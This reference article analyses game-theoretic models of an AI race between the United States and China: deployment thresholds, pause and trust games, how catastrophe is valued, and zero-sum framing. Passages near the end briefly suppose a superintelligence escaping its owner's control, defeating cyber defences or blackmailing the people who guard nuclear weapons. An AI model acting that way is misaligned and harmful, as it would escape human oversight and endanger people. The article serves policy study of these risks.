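Sharing the technology itself has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. In Armstrong's model, equal capability is the most dangerous case, because either team can win by being slightly less careful. Gan considers companies that publish every discovery immediately, which also keeps them equally capable. None can get ahead by hurrying, so they slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and governments would hardly want to publish everything for foreign rivals to use.

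### Deploying early for fear of being second

In Armstrong's model, the winner accepts risk to stay ahead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when two sides would deploy a system that they expect to do more harm than good. Each side can deploy an AGI worth *V* or keep working on its safety. Deployment costs *I* and goes well with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research. If it goes badly, both sides lose *D*.

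If the winner takes everything, the side that deploys first expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. The other side expects −(1 − π)*D*, since it gets none of the prize but faces the same risk of disaster. The difference is π*V* − *I*. The cost of catastrophe, *D*, cancels out, so it doesn't affect whether a side would rather be first or second. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Each side would therefore deploy once *V* exceeded *I*/π. But deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

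Suppose deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs 100 and the chance of success is one half. Each side would rather deploy first than second if the AGI is worth more than 20, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the AGI is worth more than 120. Between those values is the suicide region. If the AGI is worth 60, for example, the first side to deploy expects to lose 30 and the second expects to lose 50, so both hurry to be first. Doubling the cost of a catastrophe raises these losses to 80 and 100, but going first is still better by 20. The suicide region then extends from 20 to 220.

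Tan finds that mistrust makes this worse. Suppose one side thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, preventing the rival from deploying is worth an extra 10 to that side. That is enough to cover the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even an otherwise worthless AGI. Both governments could reason this way, though they can't both be right about whose system is safer. If a disaster then served as a warning and convinced them that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, it could speed up the race.

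Tan's argument is weakest in its comparison between being first and being second, which assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy immediately. In the example with an AGI worth 60, suppose that a side expects to lose nothing if both wait. Waiting is then better if it thinks there is less than a 60% chance that its rival will deploy. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 200 instead of 100, waiting would be better up to a chance of 80%. So a worse catastrophe encourages restraint unless each side is nearly certain that the other will deploy. Tan answers that his model describes a race already under way, in which a rival's acceleration is the default. That might be true in the last weeks of a sprint, but it is hard to defend for years of competition in which each side can watch the other.

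*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other. Both face a risk of disaster when AI gets ahead of what safety researchers can handle. The paper compares two outcomes, racing and keeping pace with safety. Only racing is stable if the risk is low, both are stable if it is moderate, and only keeping pace is stable if it is high. The size of the shared danger matters in this model because a firm that races knows its rival will react. Keeping pace becomes harder if a firm can hide its progress for a while, since it can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

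In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can stop permanently. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the profit from advancing alone. Both may keep racing until disaster is certain if news of a stop arrives slowly enough, or if they strongly suspect each other of being the kind of firm that never stops. Faster detection can also cause trouble when trust is moderate, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. Both models are about profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think they may apply to the United States and China.

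Tan also expects monitoring to work early in a race but fail near the end, when a follower that sees its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system. Evidence that a country has slowed down can therefore reassure its rival at a moment when evidence of how close the country is to winning would alarm it. This difference affects what governments should reveal in talks.

Sharing the prize would reduce the danger in both Tan's and Armstrong's models. In the example from Tan's model, if the second side got 40% of the AGI's value, the point at which the sides prefer to be first would rise from 20 to 100. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the idea to Armstrong's formula. If the winner gave half the prize to causes that both sides valued as much as winning, enmity of 1 would have the same effect as enmity of 0.5. With a gap of 0.3, the risk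 would fall from 70% to 40%. But a winner with a very powerful AI might refuse to pay, and perhaps nobody could force it to.

### Whether safety slows a developer down

Armstrong's result depends on safety work slowing development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this condition explicit in its own version of the race, where rivals cut work on AI alignment (making systems do what people intend) to a minimum if it slows capability growth. They have no reason to cut alignment work that doesn't slow them down.

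Some safety work makes a product better. On the forum LessWrong, a reader discussing Armstrong's paper in *ai arms race* argued that developers need at least some safety for their systems to work in the real world. A company can't sell an assistant that ignores instructions, and a military has little use for a drone that attacks its own side. But checking whether a reliable system has goals that would become dangerous later may take months and attract no customers, so developers in a race are more likely to skip this kind of safety work.

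Extra safety work may also use up only a small part of the lead. In Gan's scenario, companies spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety and the rest on serving customers. Gan's formula implies that a company that doubled its safety share by taking computing power from capability research would need about 18.6 months instead of 18. A leader four to seven months ahead could accept that delay and still be ahead, or avoid it by taking the computing power from serving customers instead.

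In that scenario, however, devoting a quarter of every racing company's computing power to safety would only reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. Slowing down together would reduce it to 4%, because researchers would have much longer to learn before the most dangerous systems arrived. If Gan is right about this, time is the most valuable safety measure. A single developer can't take much more of it without losing its lead, so Armstrong's trade-off remains even if many precautions require little sacrifice.

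### Races with no finish line

In Armstrong's model, the race ends when one team builds powerful AI. This fits the dominance doctrine, in which the first superintelligence lets its owner disarm everyone else, but not the commercial race, which has no end point. It may not fit much military competition either. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that countries developing a new fighter jet are unlikely to take extreme risks, because coming second does them relatively little harm.

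Other models divide the race into many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster and save money in each round, but any disaster harms only the developer that caused it, which is closer to a faulty product than to loss of control. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) lets developers earn money from intermediate products even if they never come first.

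A race without a finish line gives rivals more chances to respond to each other, but it can also create more chances for disaster. In one version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the overall risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Both sides are then less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless it would otherwise have been completely safe). This version is probably more realistic than one with a single launch by a single winner, because AI companies test and deploy new systems all the time.

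Armstrong's formula doesn't prove that a bigger lead always makes everyone safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, but a capable and very hostile one may not wait.

Armstrong's teams also can't pause altogether, an option that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives to governments.

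### Rivals that are not single minds

All these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker who weighs risks against rewards. Real people may respond more to what their rivals do than to the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more, but added to the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%.

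Players often made unsafe choices, even when the maximum was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option right after their opponent had, and those who were behind tended to choose it more often.

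The researchers looked for these last two patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of being behind was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, and the rules made safety slower. So the experiment can't show that governments would behave this way or that real safety work slows development. It does give some reason to doubt that real leaders will calmly calculate the odds, as leaders in the models do.

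Governments may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear one more than autocracies do, since democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes more risks when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy. But this caution may not carry over to AI.

The most serious problem with treating a country as a single competitor is that its own companies compete with one another. Suppose that a second American company is 0.05 behind the leading one, with enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese company is 0.3 behind, with enmity of 1. The American leader could stay ahead of the Chinese company with a safety level of up to 0.3, but to stay ahead of its American rival it could go no higher than 0.2. The chance of disaster would then be 80%, even if China dropped out of the race. Washington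 can require both American companies by law to slow down, but it might be reluctant while it thinks China is catching up.

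## When holding back is in each country's own interest

Even a government that could make all its companies slow down would have to decide whether that served its interests. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". But if each side could expect the other to stop too, the best choice would depend on how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing the race.

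### A model in which governments can pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, answers the objection with a game between two governments. Each chooses once, either to race for superintelligence or to pause. A government that pauses takes every precaution, so its AI arrives later but is completely safe. Racing carries a 15% chance of loss of control. One side always eventually builds superintelligence first, even if both pause, so a pause in this model is closer to going slowly than to a permanent ban. Only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe.

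The choice depends on four quantities, including the capability gap, Δ, and the winner's advantage, W, which Armstrong and colleagues write as *e*. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides. In Armstrong's model, a disaster is only as bad as losing everything to an enemy, so C is effectively 0. Roussel and colleagues let C be as large as a government thinks it is.

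The remaining quantity is technological uncertainty, σ. If both sides make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses is equivalent to adding 0.15 to a side's capability. Between equal rivals, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if σ is 0.1, but only to 68% if σ is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations somebody always succeeds, and a higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict.

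### Four possible outcomes

Let *r* be the risk from racing (0.15) and *L* a side's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. The appendix of the preprint works out how bad a catastrophe has to be before a government prefers to pause. If its rival is pausing, it should pause too when

C ≥ (W/*r*) × (1 − exp(−*r*/σ)) × *L* − 1.

If its rival is racing, it should still pause when

C ≥ ((1 − *r*)W/*r*) × (exp(*r*/σ) − 1) × *L* − 1.

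Both thresholds are higher for the follower, because it is more likely to lose.

If C is low, both sides race. If C is high enough, both pause without needing a promise from each other. Between these extremes there may be a trust game, or a lopsided outcome that Roussel and colleagues call subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Their formulas give these ranges for C:

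| Gap (Δ) | W | σ | Both race | Trust game | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | never | above 2.2 |

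Trust matters most when the rivals are close. A leader that is 0.2 ahead still has a 62% chance of winning if it pauses while the follower races, compared with 18% for an equal rival, so it may pause without any assurance that the follower will do the same. With σ at 0.1, the situation stops being a trust game once the gap is larger than about 0.13.

The follower is usually harder to persuade. With a gap of 0.1, the leader would join a mutual pause once C exceeded 0.4, but the follower would not join until C exceeded 2.8. If the model is right about this and China is behind, a pause depends more on Beijing's fear of loss of control than on Washington's.

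A smaller winner's advantage lowers all the thresholds. Between equal rivals, more uncertainty lowers them too, because cutting corners then improves a country's odds of winning by less. But when one side is clearly ahead, more uncertainty can raise the leader's thresholds, because it also makes the leader more likely to lose. Nobody knows how to convert a real lead of, say, six months into a value of Δ, so we can't tell from the table which row the United States and China are in.

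### A simplified example with two equal rivals

The example below is this reference's own simplification of the model. The two rivals are equally capable and luck plays no part, so a side that races while the other pauses is certain to win. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Racing still carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The last two columns show what each outcome is worth to one side if W is 1.

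| Outcome for one side | Value | C = 1 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 1 − W/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both race | 0.85(1 − W/2) − 0.15C | 0.28 | −0.33 |
| It pauses alone | 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C | −0.15 | −0.75 |

When C is 1, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.70 for racing, 0.50 for pausing) or races (0.28 for racing, −0.15 for pausing), yet both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. When C is 5, they are in a trust game. Racing against a paused rival yields only 0.10, so neither side wants to break a mutual pause, but a side that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

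A side that breaks a mutual pause turns an even chance of winning into a certainty, which is worth W/2 to it. But it also accepts a 15% chance of falling from a safe win to a catastrophe, a drop of 1 + C. Mutual pausing is stable only if the expected loss, 0.15 × (1 + C), is at least as large as the gain, W/2. When W is 1, C must be at least about 2.33. On this scale total defeat is 0 and victory is 1, so a catastrophe must be worse than total defeat by more than twice the gap between defeat and victory.

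Stability doesn't guarantee that the two sides will pause, since pausing alone is the worst outcome for either of them. Each has to estimate how likely the other is to pause. A side should pause if it puts that probability above

0.85W/2 ÷ [0.15 × (1 + C − W/2)].

With W at 1 and C at 5, the answer is about 52%. With C at 10 it is about 27%, so a government that feared catastrophe that much should pause even if it thought its rival would probably race. Lowering W makes both conditions easier to meet:

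| W | Mutual pausing is stable if C is at least | Confidence needed if C = 5 | Confidence needed if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 52% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 1.33 | 35% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 15% | 8% |

A smaller winner's advantage reduces both the temptation to race alone and the harm of being the only one to pause. At C = 5, halving W from 1 to 0.5 lowers the confidence needed by about as much as doubling C would. Governments may therefore be able to make a pause more attractive by making losing the race less frightening, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger of AI. The size of W is disputed, and much of the argument about whether the rivalry is zero-sum depends on it.

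In this example, a government that is certain its rival will race won't pause, however large C is. The reckless side always wins, so the government's own caution can't prevent a catastrophe. Tan reaches his bleak conclusion in much the same way, by treating the rival's acceleration as the default. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the careful side has some chance of winning, so both sides pause when C is very high.

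### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

People who favour racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control deal would be very unstable when superintelligence was close, because either side could easily break out of it and would fear that the other was about to. More recently, the commentator Hunter Ash has made a similar argument by comparing superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using and which deter attacks just by existing. But for people who fear superintelligence, building it is the same as using it. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with, and Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

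*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that number. Suppose that nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence, and that a catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as winning would be good. Building it alone is then a bad bet if the chance of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + *k*), and the race becomes a trust game. This threshold is 50% only if *k* is 1. It falls to 10% if *k* is 9, and to 1% if *k* is 99. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how sure each side needs to be that the other will hold back.

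With a 15% risk, the essay's formula requires *k* to be at least 5.67, which is equivalent to the 2.33 in the simplified example. The essay measures everything from the present world, with winning at +1 and losing at −1. The distance between them is 2, so a catastrophe that is worse than losing by 2.33 times that distance is at −5.67. People who argue about how bad loss of control would be can easily misunderstand each other if one compares it with today and the other with defeat.

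Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, conclude that the race could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. Their model for RAND, an American research institute, has two identical countries that each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a trust game if it is smaller.

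For example, suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating against a careful rival then brings an expected gain of 24. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate. If the cost is 40, mutual caution is stable, and the payoffs imply that a country should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance (24 divided by 40) that its rival will be too. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

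In all these models, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm from a catastrophe is small compared with the advantage of winning, and a trust game if it is large. The models differ on which case fits the real world. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring speed until each government recognises the risks, knows that the other does too, and has some way to check what the other is doing.

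*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the stronger claim that the race is a trust game on the racers' own assumptions. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military, including a nuclear-armed one. But a system that powerful would also be a deadly threat to the country that built it if it got out of control. It would also have to appear suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and control is likely to be hardest when progress is sudden. So the belief that makes W large should also make C large.

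They also count the risk that a rival attacks before the system is finished, and the risk that whoever controls the system seizes power at home, which would make even a safe win worth less than it seems.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game by giving each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that methods for checking compliance could work even if they were far from perfect. But they chose the payoffs to show what a trust game looks like, and the threshold is low almost entirely because they made a mutual pause so much better than any other outcome. In the simplified example with W at 1, C would have to be about 25 to give the same threshold.

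Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is the better choice. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would build it. But an agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision, even though superintelligence would be no more dangerous than before.

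Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a government can influence its rival's choice as well as guess at it, because racing makes the rival more likely to race. An American government that was 60% confident of Chinese restraint could lose that confidence by starting its own sprint. Slowing down might not work as well to encourage restraint, because the rival may conclude either that the slowdown is sincere or that this is the moment to overtake.

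In a longer version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Caution can then be stable even if a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. In the example above with a shared cost of 10, accelerating is worth an extra 14 when AGI arrives. If there is a 10% chance of that in each round, each country needs to earn only about 1.6 more per round from careful development to outweigh the gain from accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 14 more. An agreement should therefore be easier to keep while AGI still seems distant, but only if careful development earns more in the meantime. If it earns less, the wait makes racing more tempting.

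Each country can also deter cheating by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat is useless if neither can tell when the other has accelerated.

### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. But in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on that scale, and in an older survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. No calculation leads from these answers to 15%. The respondents were also estimating how advanced AI would turn out, not how much danger racing adds.

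Whether mutual pausing is stable depends heavily on the level of risk. In the simplified example with W at 1, mutual pausing is stable at a 30% risk once C reaches about 0.67, but at a 5% risk C must be at least 9. A government that trusts its own developers may well think the risk is closer to 5%, even if it thinks its rival's developers are careless.

A pause may also carry some risk. If careful development still had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 15% for racing, C would have to be at least 3.75 instead of 2.33. If the careful route had a 10% chance, C would have to be at least 8. A pause that produced little useful safety research would therefore be a poor choice, so supporters of a pause need to show what researchers would do with the time.

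Roussel and colleagues' model may also make pausing look harder than it is because, like Armstrong's, it uses the same 15% for both the risk that racing adds and the speed it gains. If precautions against a 15% risk reduced speed by only 0.05, the threshold for a mutual pause between equal rivals would fall from 1.6 to 0.3 (with W at 1 and σ at 0.1).

Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, but they publish enough of their algebra for anyone to try other numbers. Nobody has measured the most important input. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

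### Whose judgement of the danger counts

C depends on values as well as facts, so two leaders with the same evidence could reasonably disagree about it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treats defeat as worse than nuclear war. In the models, anyone who applied that view to AI would have a C below 0 and would race at almost any risk. But when colleagues worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

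The people who decide may also have interests that differ from their country's. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidential elections come every four years, so a president may favour policies that bring results before the next one. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay suggests that some decision-makers may hope superintelligence will save them from dying of old age. Such a person expects to die if it isn't built, so a catastrophe looks less bad by comparison. The essay's author thinks this is more likely to influence the heads of AI companies than governments.

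A pause is hardest to arrange when the two sides value C differently. In the simplified example with W at 1, suppose that C is 5 for Washington and 1 for Beijing. Beijing would race whatever Washington did. Washington would prefer a mutual pause, but if it understood Beijing's view it would race too, since racing is worth −0.33 to it and pausing alone is worth −0.75. Greater fear in Washington would not change the outcome. The same is true with the two capitals reversed.

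It would also be the same if C were 5 for both countries but each thought it was 1 for the other. Two governments could therefore race even though both would rather stop, because neither has convinced the other that it is afraid. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming both countries have the same information and view of the risks. Roussel and colleagues also use a single value of C and leave differing beliefs to future work.

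### How seriously people take the risk

Roussel and colleagues think people are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They point out that in March 2023 over 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and the next month 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks at a summit in Britain. By May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

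Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and it doesn't show a steady rise. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues say that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend, and cites the danger of falling behind competitors as a reason not to regulate. In late 2024, a congressional commission on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first.

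The American public is more worried than its government appears to be. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. In an October 2025 poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity some day. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction, but the questions are too different to show a trend. None of these polls measures C, because pollsters asked how likely or worrying a disaster is, not what people would give up to avoid one.

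Chinese views are harder to judge. Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a recent speech, but the essay's author admits that an outsider can't easily tell what that means for policy. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not racing to superintelligence now, the reason could be caution, but it could equally be doubt that superintelligence is possible soon. In that case, Beijing might start racing as soon as it changed its mind.

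Rendall and colleagues also warn that fear can fade without the danger shrinking. Because no nuclear war has happened, governments act as if deterrence will always work. A few years of powerful AI systems behaving well could make governments similarly complacent, even if the next generation was much harder to control.

People's actions don't reliably show how afraid they are. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and both are still building frontier systems. They may think winning is worth the risk, but in a trust game, someone who badly wanted everyone to stop would also keep racing if they expected rivals to continue.

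## Why the rivalry is called zero-sum, and whether it is

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a safe win is worth 1 to a government and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. If there were no danger of losing control, the two governments' results would add up to 2 − W whoever won. The contest would then be zero-sum even if defeat were fairly mild, because anything that improved one side's chances would hurt the other's. American politicians and executives who call the rivalry zero-sum usually mean, more loosely, that losing to China would be so bad, with W close to 1, that hardly any danger from racing could outweigh it. They give several reasons, and one can accept some and reject others.

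### Lasting dominance for whoever comes first

President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. If he means a race to superintelligence, the claim rests on the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first country to reach it could permanently control all the others. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan-style project the same year.

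The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes what such dominance might look like. A superintelligence might get through any cyber defence, shut down an enemy's command systems and outwit its commanders, leaving the enemy as helpless as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors. Unlike in ordinary economic competition, the loser would never get a second chance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. Disempowerment here means that either the Communist Party has lost power or China is no longer a great power. If Beijing believes this premise, W is close to 1 for China, whatever Washington intends.

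One objection is that dominance may depend more on the size of the lead than on who is first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country might need to be at level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15, whereas people who favour racing seem to assume that some level gives whoever reaches it power over everyone below, even a rival one level down. The paper also cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that a country could quickly turn an advance in AI into military dominance. On this view, a country with the best AI would still need huge numbers of drones and other weapons, and factories to make them.

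Such a long lead would be hard to keep because followers can copy. Security specialists grade AI companies' defences from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning a company can stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the leading companies at 2 or 3 and think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes would get them to 4. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run what they copy. A lead would be easier to keep if AI proves better at protecting networks than at breaking into them, which nobody yet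 knows.

Fearon objects, in the same collection, that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that lost the race. Invading a state that can destroy some of your cities is dangerous, however good your drones are. An attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying or stopping every weapon, and Fearon goes through the ways AI might make this possible. If AI could break into the systems that control nuclear weapons, their owner could disconnect them from outside networks. If AI made missile defence nearly perfect, the other side could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. A general could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no amount of intelligence would let an enemy predict the result. The attacker also couldn't rehearse a disarming strike, so an enormous number of things would have to go right the first time.

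Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. He also accepts that AI might make today's nuclear forces easier to attack, and that their owners would then rush to restore them, at great expense and some risk. Rendall and colleagues object more broadly that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine, because people guessing at the limits of superintelligence may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

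Fearon replies that if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing would make no sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. The only rational policy would be to stop all work on it everywhere. The dominance argument therefore supports racing only if superintelligence would be strong enough to defeat nuclear deterrence but still manageable for its owner. That is possible, but it is a narrower claim than the slogans suggest. Fearon's argument also offers limited comfort to countries without nuclear weapons, which a country leading in AI might still be able to coerce.

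Like Katzke and Futerman, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sudden progress, the most likely way to gain a decisive lead, would also raise the risk of loss of control. They use this point and the difficulty of keeping a long lead to revise the usual payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because dominance is uncertain.

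They conclude that racing is no longer always the best choice. But with those numbers, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, and they argue that racing provokes the rival. Still, mild doubt about whether racing is always best isn't enough to make restraint attractive. If racing alone were worth only 2, a government would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

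The belief in dominance can be dangerous even if it is false. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces how the idea spread from AI safety circles into American chip policy. He expects neither country to let the other reach AGI first without some response. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have. Triolo is a strong critic of the chip controls, but supporters of racing have to acknowledge this danger too, because the more decisive the prize seems, the more reason a losing rival has to attack.

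### Gains that matter only by comparison

People who doubt that anyone could dominate the world may still think that security depends on relative gains. If a country doubles its military AI while its rival quadruples its own, the country may be less safe than before. Suppose that two countries, A and B, have AI capabilities *a* and *b*, and that each judges its position by its own capability minus ψ (the Greek letter psi) times the other's:

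A's position = *a* − ψ*b*, and B's position = *b* − ψ*a*.

When ψ is 0, each country cares only about its own capability. When ψ is 1, each cares only about the gap. The two results then always add up to zero, so the rivalry is exactly zero-sum. For anything in between, they add up to (1 − ψ)(*a* + *b*), and both countries can gain at once. The table shows what happens if a deal adds 2 to A's capability and 3 to B's:

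| ψ | Change for A | Change for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | +3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | +1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Country A rejects the deal once ψ is above two thirds, even though the deal would make it more capable. When ψ is 0.9, both countries accept only if the smaller gain is at least nine tenths of the larger one. Rivals who care a great deal about the gap can therefore still make deals, but they will keep arguing about whether the terms are equal.

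ψ should depend on what the rival could do with its gains. It should be high for systems that find submarines or break into power grids, and low for a model that diagnoses cancer. Fearon's argument also matters, because a country that can deter an invasion whatever happens has less reason to fear a modest change in the gap. But governments may apply the highest value to everything. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that in both capitals the first question about any proposal to cooperate is whether it helps the other side.

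Some people in Washington have an economic contest in mind instead. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this version of winning to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. For David Sacks, winning means that the world runs on American technology instead of China's. Market shares add up to 100%, so a contest over them is zero-sum. But the market can grow, and an American company may be better off with 60% of a huge market than with 80% of a small one. A government that judges success only by market share would count the fall from 80% to 60% as a loss, even if the company's profits rose.

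If ψ is 1, a country cares only about the gap, so one with a capability of 60 and a rival at 100 rates its position at −40. If a runaway AI then destroyed everything both countries had, the rating would rise to 0. No sane government would call that an improvement, so a realistic formula has to count survival separately. Let *K* be what each country loses in a catastrophe and *p* the chance of one. Subtracting the expected loss, *pK*, from each position makes the two add up to −2*pK* even if ψ is 1, so anything that lowers *p* is good for both.

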